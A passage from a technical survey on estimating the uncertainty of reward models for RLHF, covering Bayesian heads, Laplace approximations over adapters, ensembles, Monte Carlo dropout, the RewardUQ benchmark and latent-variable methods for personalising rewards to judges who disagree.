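| Votes for the response with more of feature 1 | Factor | Uncertainty along feature 1 | Uncertainty along feature 2 |
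|---|---|---|---|
| Any (factor left out) | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 73 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

A nearly unanimous vote shows that the margin is large, but not how large, because a margin of 3 predicts 95 votes out of 100 and a margin of 4 predicts 98.

*RewardUQ* leaves the factors out to save computation. They depend on the current weights, so the whole sum would need recalculating with every new estimate. Without them, a new comparison adds one outer product, which is convenient when researchers collect comparisons in rounds. The unweighted matrix also has some theoretical support. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses it in a confidence bound for linear Bradley-Terry rewards, with a constant that depends on how large the weights may be. But that bound is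 not a posterior standard deviation, and in the example the shortcut gives at most half the posterior standard deviation.

Two further choices in *RewardUQ* make the intervals hard to read as probabilities. First, it sets the bounds on a reward at the mean ± $u/2$. Along feature 1 this is ±0.05, which contains only about 20% of the properly weighted posterior for the evenly split votes. Second, it uses the same $\lambda$ in the formula for $\hat w$, which averages the loss over comparisons, and in the Hessian, which sums it, so the two imply different priors. With 62,000 comparisons, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 in the averaged loss is equivalent to a prior precision of 620, while the Hessian uses 0.01. The intervals can still rank responses by certainty.

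### The uncertainty of a margin

The uncertainties of two rewards do not determine the uncertainty of their margin. The same weights produce both rewards, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of the margin is

$$s^2=(z_1-z_2)^\top H^{-1}(z_1-z_2).$$

If two Welsh answers both have 3 units of feature 2 and only the first contains a unit of explanation, the evenly split votes give each reward an uncertainty of about 3.0. The margin has an uncertainty of only 0.20, because any error in the Welsh feature's weight shifts both rewards by the same amount. Treating the rewards as independent and adding their variances would give 4.2. The more conservative method in *RewardUQ* subtracts the lower bound of one reward from the upper bound of the other, which amounts to an uncertainty of 6.0 before scaling. That would be correct only if the two errors were perfectly negatively correlated.

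But the small figure of 0.20 depends on a strong assumption. A linear head with these two features adds the same amount to the reward for an explanation in Welsh as for one in English. If the backbone had a third feature for explanations in Welsh, that feature would never have varied in the training data, and the margin would be uncertain again.

Now suppose the votes were 73 to 27 and only the explained answer is in Welsh. The most probable margin is 0.95, the same as for two English answers, but the margin's standard deviation is 3.0 instead of 0.22. MacKay's approximation gives a preference probability of 0.61 for this pair and 0.72 for the English one. The probability that the true margin has the opposite sign is $\Phi(-|m|/s)$, which is 0.38 for this pair and practically zero for the English one. Ono and colleagues derive this formula for the difference between one response's reward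 and the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

These variances can also guide data collection. Cercola and colleagues' method chooses the next pair for a person to judge. It takes a promising response and picks a rival, scoring candidates partly by their strength and partly by the variance of the predicted win probability. In 38 simulated runs on a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem, an equal mix of the two criteria needed the fewest comparisons. Including the variance therefore helped somewhat, though the problem was far smaller than those involving language models.

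### Laplace approximation over adapters

A posterior over the head takes the feature vectors as given, so it leaves out uncertainty about the backbone that produces them. If the backbone turns a Welsh tenancy clause into a vector much like those of its English training texts, the computed uncertainty will be low. Ono and colleagues split the squared sensitivity of a reward difference into a part due to the head and a part due to the backbone. The backbone's part cannot be negative, so for weight changes of a given size, a calculation on the head alone may understate how far the reward difference might move but cannot overstate it.

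Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it possible to include deeper layers. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0+BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. In an early application to reward models, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model with LoRA in the usual way, then fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights $\theta$.

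The reward is not a linear function of the adapter weights, so they replaced it with a linear approximation around the trained values $\hat\theta$. If $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, then

$$r_\theta(x,y)\approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)+g^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad \mathrm{Var}[r]\approx g^\top H^{-1}g .$$

When $\theta$ is just the linear head, the gradient is the feature vector $z$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When $\theta$ includes adapter weights, scoring a response needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward pass. Even a million adapter weights would give the Hessian $10^{12}$ entries, so a large adapter again requires an approximation of the matrix. But the posterior then includes some of the uncertainty about the features. Yang and colleagues used the variance to penalise uncertain responses in best-of-$n$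 sampling.

They also combined the method with an ensemble of separately trained reward models. They averaged the members' rewards and, assuming independence, divided the average variance by the number of members. Five members that each have a variance of 1 would give 0.2, which is probably too low. The members learn from the same comparisons, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the formula leaves out the differences between their mean rewards. Treating the members as five equally plausible models would give a variance of 1 plus the variance of their means.

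### Ensembles of models, adapters and heads

Researchers can estimate uncertainty without a Hessian by training an ensemble of $K$ reward models with different random starting points or different data. They use the mean of the rewards as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, describes a compute-intensive version. Each member is a complete copy of a pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised last layer, and training adjusts all of its weights. Every comparison gets a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, drawn separately for each member, so each learns from a different random half of the data.

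Sharing a backbone greatly reduces the resources an ensemble needs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten linear heads on one Gemma-2B backbone. The heads have 20,480 weights in total, while the full model takes up 9.34 gigabytes. All ten rewards need only one pass through the backbone. An ensemble of adapters also stores only one backbone, but each adapter changes the calculation inside it, so eight adapters require eight passes.

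The members are separate solutions to the training problem, and their spread matches a posterior only under certain conditions. The two-feature example shows what these are. Suppose each head starts from a random draw from the prior, and training penalises its distance from that starting point with strength $\lambda$. This is close to the penalty that *RewardUQ* uses to keep its heads diverse. If $c$ is the curvature that the data add in some direction, which is 25 along feature 1 for evenly split votes, the standard deviations in that direction are

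$$\text{ensemble: } \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda+c},\qquad \text{posterior: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda+c}} .$$

The ensemble and the posterior both have a spread of 1 along feature 2, but along feature 1 the ensemble's spread is 0.04 and the posterior's is 0.20. The heads all learn from the same 100 votes, so their spread leaves out the chance variation in those votes. Adding Gleave and Irving's random weights of 0 and 2 would include this variation and raise the spread to about 0.20. An ensemble without this resampling can still identify unfamiliar directions, but it understates the uncertainty in familiar ones.

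Ensemble members can also share mistakes that no change to the last layer would reveal. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the three tasks, models from different pretraining runs picked a different winner out of 16 responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also rated each other's top choices higher than separately pretrained models did. Nearly all ensembles are built on one pretrained backbone, so they miss the uncertainty that comes from pretraining.

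### Why ensembles need centred rewards

Bradley-Terry training does not fix the zero point of the rewards for a prompt, so each member of an ensemble can choose its own. Suppose three members give a pair of responses the rewards 2 and 1, 12 and 11, and −4 and −5. All three agree on a margin of 1, yet the standard deviation of the first reward is 8.1. The minimum or median across members is just as meaningless, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Their solution adds a small penalty to the training loss:

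$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centred}}=\mathcal{L}+\eta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when the two rewards sum to zero, whatever their difference. In the example, all three members would give 0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation would correctly be zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term so that the spread reflects real uncertainty instead of arbitrary offsets between heads. After training, one can also subtract each member's average reward for the prompt, or use only the spread of the margins.

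Offsets can have a large effect on real models. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and measured how much they disagreed on the four parts of RewardBench. The figures are average variances across the ten models, on a reward scale of 1 to 20.

| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the chosen response's reward | Variance of the margin |
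|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors in the two rewards were independent and equally large, the margin would have twice the variance of a single reward, or about 9.4 on Reasoning. That is more than 100 times the actual variance. Judged by single rewards, the models look about as uncertain on Reasoning as on Chat, but they almost completely agree on the Reasoning margins and still disagree substantially on the Chat margins.

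### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. It scores the same response several times with different random selections, called masks, and uses the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that each mask corresponds to a draw from an approximate posterior over the weights. In variational inference terms, the family $\mathcal{Q}$ contains distributions in which each group of weights is either present or zero.

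This family is restrictive, and the result depends heavily on the dropout rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an engineering comparison, explains that the variance collapses if the rate is too low and the model's predictions suffer if it is too high. A linear head shows another weakness. If dropout removes each feature with probability $p$ and rescales the rest to keep the mean unchanged, the variance of the reward is

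$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k w_k^2 z_k^2 .$$

The amount of data does not appear in this formula. In the two-feature example with 73 votes out of 100, the weights are 0.95 and 0. A dropout rate of 0.1 gives an uncertainty of 0.32 along feature 1, which the data cover well, and 0 along feature 2, which they do not cover. The corresponding posterior uncertainties are 0.22 and 1.0. With 100 times as many comparisons, the posterior uncertainty along feature 1 would fall to about a tenth of its value, while the dropout uncertainty would hardly change. A deep network doesn't follow this formula exactly, and some versions of dropout learn the rate during training, so the rate can shrink as data accumulate. But a large dropout variance alone is not evidence that the training data were scarce.

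The version in *RewardUQ* has no reward head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs and treats the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scale, and $Z(x)$ cancels from the margin because it depends only on the prompt. Dropout acts just before the output layer, so 20 masks require computing that layer 20 times, but not the whole network. Most of the computation is in training, because DPO adjusts the entire language model.

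### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* runs the same tests on four of these methods: the Bayesian linear head, 20 small neural-network heads on one backbone, eight LoRA adapters, and DPO with dropout. The base models come from the general-purpose Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and DPO with dropout were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

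The researchers chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. They then also trained the models on a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and on the Tulu 3 mixture of about 273,000. All the final tests used RewardBench.

Each model gives every reward an upper and a lower bound, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident predictions among them. The ranking score is

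$$RS_a=\frac{C_T}{T+aF}-\frac{C_F}{F+aT}.$$

With $a=0$, it compares the share of correct predictions that are confident with the share of incorrect predictions that are confident. With $a=1$, it is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident incorrect ones, divided by the total number of pairs, so it depends much more on accuracy. The published ranking uses $a=0.2$ as a compromise.

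This compromise can favor a model that expresses no uncertainty. Suppose two models each get 800 out of 1,000 pairs right. The first is confident about half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its errors, so its confidence helps distinguish the two. The second gives every reward an interval of zero width, which makes it confident about every prediction, including its 200 errors.

| Model | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | $RS_0$ | $RS_{0.2}$ | $RS_1$ |
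|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 400 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Zero-width intervals | 800 | 200 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second model scores higher at $a=0.2$ although it can't separate its errors from its correct predictions. The score also depends on how far the interval extends on each side, which was two standard deviations for the ensembles and dropout but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. So a high score is only partly evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

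Two calibration errors provide a separate check. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. If the model's average prediction in a bin is 0.8 and the first response wins 70% of the time, the gap is 0.1. The expected bound calibration error counts only violations of the bounds. If the observed frequency in a bin is 0.70, an average upper bound of 0.65 adds 0.05 to the error, while one of 0.75 adds nothing. Very wide intervals always pass this test. The researchers considered only settings that kept the two errors below 0.05 and 0.01, respectively, then chose the one with the best ranking score. This gives some protection against intervals that are too narrow.

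The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. Larger models were more accurate and more often confident when correct, but their confident errors did not fall as quickly.

Calibration differed little between the methods. For the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, the calibration error stayed below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.01. Across all the experiments, the bound error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller models predicted mostly probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident when they predicted probabilities further from it.

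The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small heads did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones, where they fell behind the adapters and DPO with dropout, which can adjust the features during training. This makes sense, because a head on a fixed backbone can only use distinctions that the feature vector already contains. But the Skywork models' advantage comes partly from data, since they had already learned from about 95 times as many preference pairs as the largest training set in the comparison. The advantage appears in accuracy as well as in the confidence measures.

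*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for dropout and ensembles. On three preference datasets, selecting the predictions with the lowest uncertainty usually gave better results than selecting at random, but the gains varied with the dataset and the measure. The paper argues for its own method, which performed better.

*RewardUQ* deliberately ran no policy optimisation, to assess the quality of the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Its test responses were ordinary benchmark answers, not outputs from a policy optimised against the reward models. The results therefore don't show which method's uncertainty would rise on the padded or repetitive answers that over-optimisation tends to produce.

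## Latent variables for judges who differ

A posterior over the weights still assumes that all judges share one true reward. Suppose half the judges like short answers and half like long ones. Between a short and a long answer to the same question, the margin is 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, so each judge picks the length they like 88% of the time. The pooled votes split evenly, so a Bradley-Terry model learns a margin of zero even though every judge has a strong preference, and more data only make the posterior narrower around zero. If 60% of the judges liked long answers, the learned margin would be 0.31 in favour of the long answer. Best-of-$n$ sampling would then pick the long answer for everyone, including the 40% who strongly prefer the short one.

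Distributional preference learning would give the answers wide reward distributions, but it would not tell us which judge wants what. A few labels from the judge will. With two equal groups, each vote for a short answer multiplies the odds that the voter belongs to the short-answer group by $e^2$, or about 7.4:

| Votes by one judge | Probability of the short-answer group | Predicted probability of choosing short next | Epistemic variance |
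|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.145 |
| 1 short | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.061 |
| 2 short | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.010 |
| 3 short | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.001 |

The epistemic variance here is uncertainty about what kind of person is judging, and three consistent labels almost remove it. One vote for each length would return it to 0.145. The aleatoric variance is 0.105 in every row because judges still go against their own taste 12% of the time.

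In the example, the two groups are known. A latent-variable reward model has to learn from the data both what kinds of judge there are and which kind each judge is.

### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (VPL), describe each user by a hidden vector $v$. The model's encoder infers a distribution over $v$ from $D_h$, a handful of pairs that user $h$ has labelled. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, and a small network combines the two embeddings of a pair into one vector. A self-attention layer then merges the vectors for all the user's pairs and outputs the means and variances of a Gaussian, $q(v\mid D_h)$.

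The other part is a reward model with an extra input. It takes a sample of $v$ along with the embedding of a new response and returns $r(x,y,v)$. For a given $v$, the choice probabilities follow Bradley-Terry:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,v)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,v)-r(x,y_2,v)\big).$$

Training adjusts both parts together to maximise an ELBO, averaged over users:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q(v\mid D_h)}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+,v)-r(x_i,y_i^-,v)\big)\Big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(v\mid D_h)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

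The KL term here penalizes the information that $v$ carries about the user. Since the first term is an average over $n$ labels, a weight of $\gamma=1/n$ gives the ordinary ELBO. The model needs no further training for a new user. They label a few pairs, and the encoder computes their distribution over $v$ in one pass.

Poddar and colleagues also use the Gaussian to choose which pairs to ask a user about. They pick the set they expect to learn most about $v$ from, and in simulated robot tasks this worked as well as asking twice as many random questions. Different values of $v$ produced rewards on very different scales, which interferes with training one policy for many users. They therefore replaced the raw reward with the average probability that a response beats the others in the data, which is always between 0 and 1.

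### Results with simulated users

No large preference dataset had users who disagreed strongly, so Poddar and colleagues made their own. In Pets, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four animals and disagree about the middle two. UF-P-2 uses the separate quality scores in UltraFeedback to simulate one user who always chooses the more helpful response and another who always chooses the more honest one. UF-P-4 has four such users.

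| Data and base model | Bradley-Terry | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs in dispute, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UF-P-2, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

The baselines were unlikely to do well on UF-P-2 because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. If two equally common users disagree on every pair, no single reward can be right more than half the time. The result shows that the encoder can identify the user, but it doesn't measure how much VPL would gain on ordinary data, where people often agree.

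Identifying the user was also fairly easy. Each user answered two to eight questions from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2. Poddar and colleagues name this fixed survey as an assumption they would like to relax. VPL tolerates careless answers. It still beat the baselines when 25% of a user's answers were reversed, and it fell to the level of Bradley-Terry at 50%, where the answers contain no information.

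### Posterior collapse

The reward model in VPL can ignore $v$. If it does, the first term of the objective no longer depends on the encoder, and the KL term, however small its weight, pulls every user's Gaussian back to the prior. This failure is called posterior collapse and is well known in variational autoencoders. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found it in VPL and believe they are the first to report it in preference learning. They attribute it to noisy labels and long texts, which make a useful $v$ hard to learn, and to a reward model that can predict most choices from the prompt and response alone.

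They tested for it by reversing all of a user's choices and running the encoder again. In a working model the mean of the Gaussian changed sign and its variance stayed the same, as one would hope, since the opposite answers contain equally much information. In a collapsed model neither changed. Their accuracies with Llama-3.2-3B, including those of their own method, SPL, were:

| Data | Bradley-Terry | VPL | SPL |
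|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P-4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

On UF-P-4, the means of VPL's Gaussians did not vary between users in any dimension, at any of the three KL weights tested. On UF-P-2, 88% of the dimensions did vary between users at the KL weight used for the table, but VPL was no more accurate than Bradley-Terry. A latent vector can therefore differ between users without making the reward model more accurate.

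The Bradley-Terry score of 62% on UF-P-2 is odd, given that Poddar and colleagues reported about 50%. A single reward can reach 62% only if the two users agree on some of the pairs or one user is more common than the other, so the two versions of the test can't be equivalent. SPL's gain on UF-P-2, from 62.3% to 63.3%, is also small. The evidence for SPL is stronger on UF-P-4, where it gained 4.5 points.

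SPL adds a loss that pushes the encoder towards the mirrored behaviour in the swap test, replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution, and lets $v$ affect the reward more for some users than for others. In an ablation with Llama-3.1-8B on UF-P-4, the mirror loss alone had no effect (57.2%, still collapsed). The flexible distribution alone reached 59.1%, and the two together reached 62.1%.

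Collapse also changes what the variance of $q(v\mid D_h)$ means. In principle, this variance measures how uncertain the model is about one person because it has too few of their labels. A collapsed encoder gives every user the prior's variance, which looks as if the model knows nothing about any of them, but the rewards do not depend on $v$.

Even without collapse, the width of the distribution depends on $\gamma$, which Kim and Kim set to values between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. For a given reward model, the distribution that maximises the objective is as narrow as a posterior based on $1/\gamma$ labels, no matter how few the user gave. At their middle value of $3\times10^{-6}$, that is about 330,000 labels. A real encoder won't reach this optimum, but the width it learns still can't be read as a degree of belief.

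### Tests with real users

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared VPL with other methods in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using choices by real people: 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of contested topics. They kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, so the questions are hard. In their own method, a language model guesses why a user made each choice, keeps the explanations that predict the same user's other choices, and then writes a short persona for the prompt of a language-model judge.

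They also tested PAL, the Pluralistic Alignment Framework, which is an ideal-point model. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced such models in 1950. Each person has a point $a_u$ in feature space and prefers whatever lies nearest to it, for instance with the reward

$$r_u(x,y)=-\lVert z-a_u\rVert^2 .$$

Someone whose ideal answer has 200 words would rank a 250-word answer above both a 50-word and a 600-word one, but a linear head on length cannot produce that ranking. PAL represents each user's ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by all users, so adding a new user only requires estimating a set of weights. It estimates a single value for each weight, without a distribution.

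| Method and base model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2 ± 4.1% | 51.7 ± 1.3% |
| Judge with persona and examples, 3B | 54.8 ± 4.1% | 52.1 ± 1.3% |
| VPL, 3B | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 58.3 ± 1.8% |
| PAL, 3B | 60.6 ± 5.6% | 56.8 ± 1.8% |
| Plain judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 52.8 ± 1.2% |
| Judge with persona and examples, 8B | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 55.2 ± 1.3% |
| VPL, 8B | 54.9 ± 5.7% | 58.2 ± 1.8% |
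| PAL, 8B | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.2 ± 1.7% |

The margins of error in the Chatbot Arena results are so wide that almost none of the methods can be ranked. On PRISM, VPL clearly outperforms the judges, but the judges weren't fine-tuned on this kind of data, so VPL's lead may not come from modeling the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Bradley-Terry model and VPL on the same data. VPL was less accurate in all six settings, by 0.9 points on PRISM and by up to 3.8 points elsewhere, which suggests that modeling the user doesn't explain its lead over the judges. This comparison is limited because VPL was a baseline for their own method and the base model, Qwen3-0.6B, was small. Still, VPL's large gains have so far come from simulated users who disagree by design.

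### Labels without identities

VPL needs to know which labels came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) object in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that such records are often missing or anonymised. An arbitrary number for each annotator would be enough, but a model like VPL does need some way to group the labels. If every judge gives one label, an even split between short and long answers could come from two groups with opposite tastes or from judges who don't care. If each judge gave two labels, the two would agree 79% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

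Kalra and colleagues' alternative, P3L, turns each comparison into the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected options and finds the principal components of these differences, an approach that Luo and colleagues had used for language. Each component $w_i$ and its opposite serve as possible directions of preference. A new user answers $n$ questions with differences $d_1,\dots,d_n$, and each direction gets a weight

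$$k_i\propto\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w_i^\top d_j)\Big).$$

When the data don't identify the judges, the crowd's opinions have little effect on the principal components. Reversing a vote reverses the sign of its difference vector, but the components depend on products in which the sign cancels, apart from a correction for the mean. If the crowd is evenly divided, the mean is near zero, so the components show only how the options differ, and the personalisation comes almost entirely from the new user's answers.

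The weights aren't a posterior either, because they use the average log-likelihood where Bayes' rule uses the sum. If every answer favours one direction over its exact opposite by a margin of 1, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269 whether there has been one answer or a thousand. A posterior would put the odds at about 22,000 to 1 after ten answers. P3L therefore can't represent having more evidence about one user than another.

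The experiments used simulated driving and robot control, with no language. VPL predicted new users' choices less accurately than a single shared reward on five of six tasks, and Kalra and colleagues again observed collapse. In the hardest kitchen task, where each user wants a robot arm to do one of four things, accuracy was 55.3% for the shared reward, 51.7% for VPL and 72.2% for P3L. A version of P3L that uses user identities reached 78.4%. Identities made a much larger difference to the policies trained on these rewards. The robot did what the user wanted 66% of the time when P3L used identities, 5% when it did not, and 10% with VPL. So P3L can predict choices without identities, but in this task that was not enough to train a useful policy.

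They also criticise VPL for requiring a fixed number of answers from each new user. This applies to the control version, whose encoder starts with a fixed-size layer, but the self-attention layer in the language version can take any number of pairs.

### Variational Reward Factorization

Reward factorisation gives all users the same $K$ reward functions, called bases, and lets each user weight them differently:

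$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),\qquad w_{u,k}\ge0,\quad \sum_k w_{u,k}=1 .$$

An ideal-point model with squared distances and prototypes is a special case. When a user's weights on the prototypes sum to one, expanding the squares shows that the margin for the user's own point equals the weighted average of the prototypes' margins.

The method of Lee and colleagues, Variational Reward Factorization or VRF, puts distributions on both the users and the bases. The encoder turns each of a user's labelled pairs into its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. Multiplying the Gaussians together gives the distribution for the user:

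$$\frac{1}{s_u^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{s_i^2},\qquad \mu_u=s_u^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{s_i^2}.$$

Each base also has a Gaussian in the same space, with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$. The user's weight on a base depends on the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, which for $D$ dimensions and with a division by $D$ is

$$W_{u,k}^2=\frac1D\big(\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert s_u-s_k\rVert^2\big).$$

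A softmax converts small distances into large weights. A training penalty keeps the bases apart, and a mixture of the bases' Gaussians replaces VPL's single standard normal as the prior. A user with only one or two labels therefore ends up near a style the model has learned from other people.

The loss treats the margin as uncertain whenever the bases disagree. If base $k$ gives a pair the margin $\Delta_k$, then

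$$\mu_\Delta=\sum_k w_{u,k}\Delta_k,\qquad s_\Delta^2=\sum_k w_{u,k}(\Delta_k-\mu_\Delta)^2,$$

and MacKay's approximation turns the two into a preference probability. Suppose one base rewards brevity and the other detail, with margins of 2 and −2 for a short answer over a long one. A user who puts all the weight on brevity prefers the short answer with probability 0.88. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean margin is 1.6 and the variance 1.44, so the probability is 0.78, where the ordinary formula would give 0.83. With equal weights it is 0.5. Lee and colleagues call this a variance-attenuated loss, because a pair on which the user's bases conflict has less influence on training.

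| Data | Bradley-Terry | VPL | PAL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.4% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR summaries, 150 labels per user | 60.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% |

VRF gains most on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are weighted combinations of existing reward models, the same form VRF assumes. With real people, its gain over Bradley-Terry is about two points. On PRISM, its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new user had labelled only one pair. Replacing the attenuated loss with the ordinary one lowered accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below plain Bradley-Terry, so VRF seems to depend heavily on the attenuated loss.

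The calibration results are mixed. VRF reduced the expected calibration error from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM, and from 0.135 to 0.076 on TL;DR with 100 labels per user. With 150 labels per user, its error was slightly higher than Bradley-Terry's (0.122 against 0.116). Its log-losses on TL;DR were 0.686 and 0.720, about the same as giving every pair a probability of 0.5.

### What the variances in VRF measure

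VRF has one variance for the user and another for the margin, and Lee and colleagues say that these capture uncertainty at different levels. The user's variance, $s_u^2$, falls with every label, so it does reflect how much data the user has provided. Lee and colleagues also present it as a sign of varied tastes. In their example, two users each labelled ten pairs, and the one with preferences spread over five bases has a larger $s_u$ than the one who concentrates on two. But the formula for $s_u$ does not contain the means $\mu_i$. Two pairs with variances of 1 give a user variance of 0.5 whether their means are 2 and −2 or both 2. The encoder handles each pair separately, so it cannot detect that they conflict. Any difference between the two users in the example must come from the variances it assigned to individual pairs.

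$s_u$ also affects the reward in a strange way. If all the bases have Gaussians of the same width, $s_u$ adds the same amount to every distance and cancels out of the weights. If the widths differ, a user about whom little is known gets more weight on the wider bases. Averaging the reward over the user's possible positions would be the more obvious way to handle this uncertainty.

The margin's variance, $s_\Delta^2$, measures conflict between criteria. In the example, it is highest for someone who consistently cares half about brevity and half about detail, and it would stay that high even after 10,000 labels had fixed those weights exactly. It doesn't measure ignorance about unfamiliar text, because the $K$ bases are fixed functions after training. For the Welsh tenancy clause, they might all extrapolate to the same wrong margin, which would make $s_\Delta^2$ zero.

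### A Beta distribution from examples in the prompt

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the labelled pairs directly into the reward model's prompt instead of using a user vector. Their method, variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), places a Beta distribution over the preference probability $p$ itself. The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and is the standard choice for an unknown probability. For example, if the prior is a flat Beta(1, 1) and seven votes out of ten favour the first response, Bayes' rule gives Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67.

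The examples in the prompt are choices between other responses to other questions, so ICRM cannot simply count them as votes. A network estimates the distribution instead. Its head has two outputs for each response, a utility $u$ and a confidence score $c$, and for a pair they give

$$p\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\,(1-\mu)\tau\big),\qquad \mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2),\qquad \tau=1+\log(1+e^{c_1})+\log(1+e^{c_2}).$$

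The mean $\mu$ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and the concentration $\tau$ acts like a number of votes. Training minimises the negative expected log-likelihood plus a KL penalty for departing from the flat prior. The penalty has weight $\gamma_N=\gamma/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

Hong and colleagues prove that for a single observed choice the best values are

$$\tau^\star=2+\frac1{\gamma_N},\qquad \mu^\star=\frac{1+1/\gamma_N}{2+1/\gamma_N}.$$

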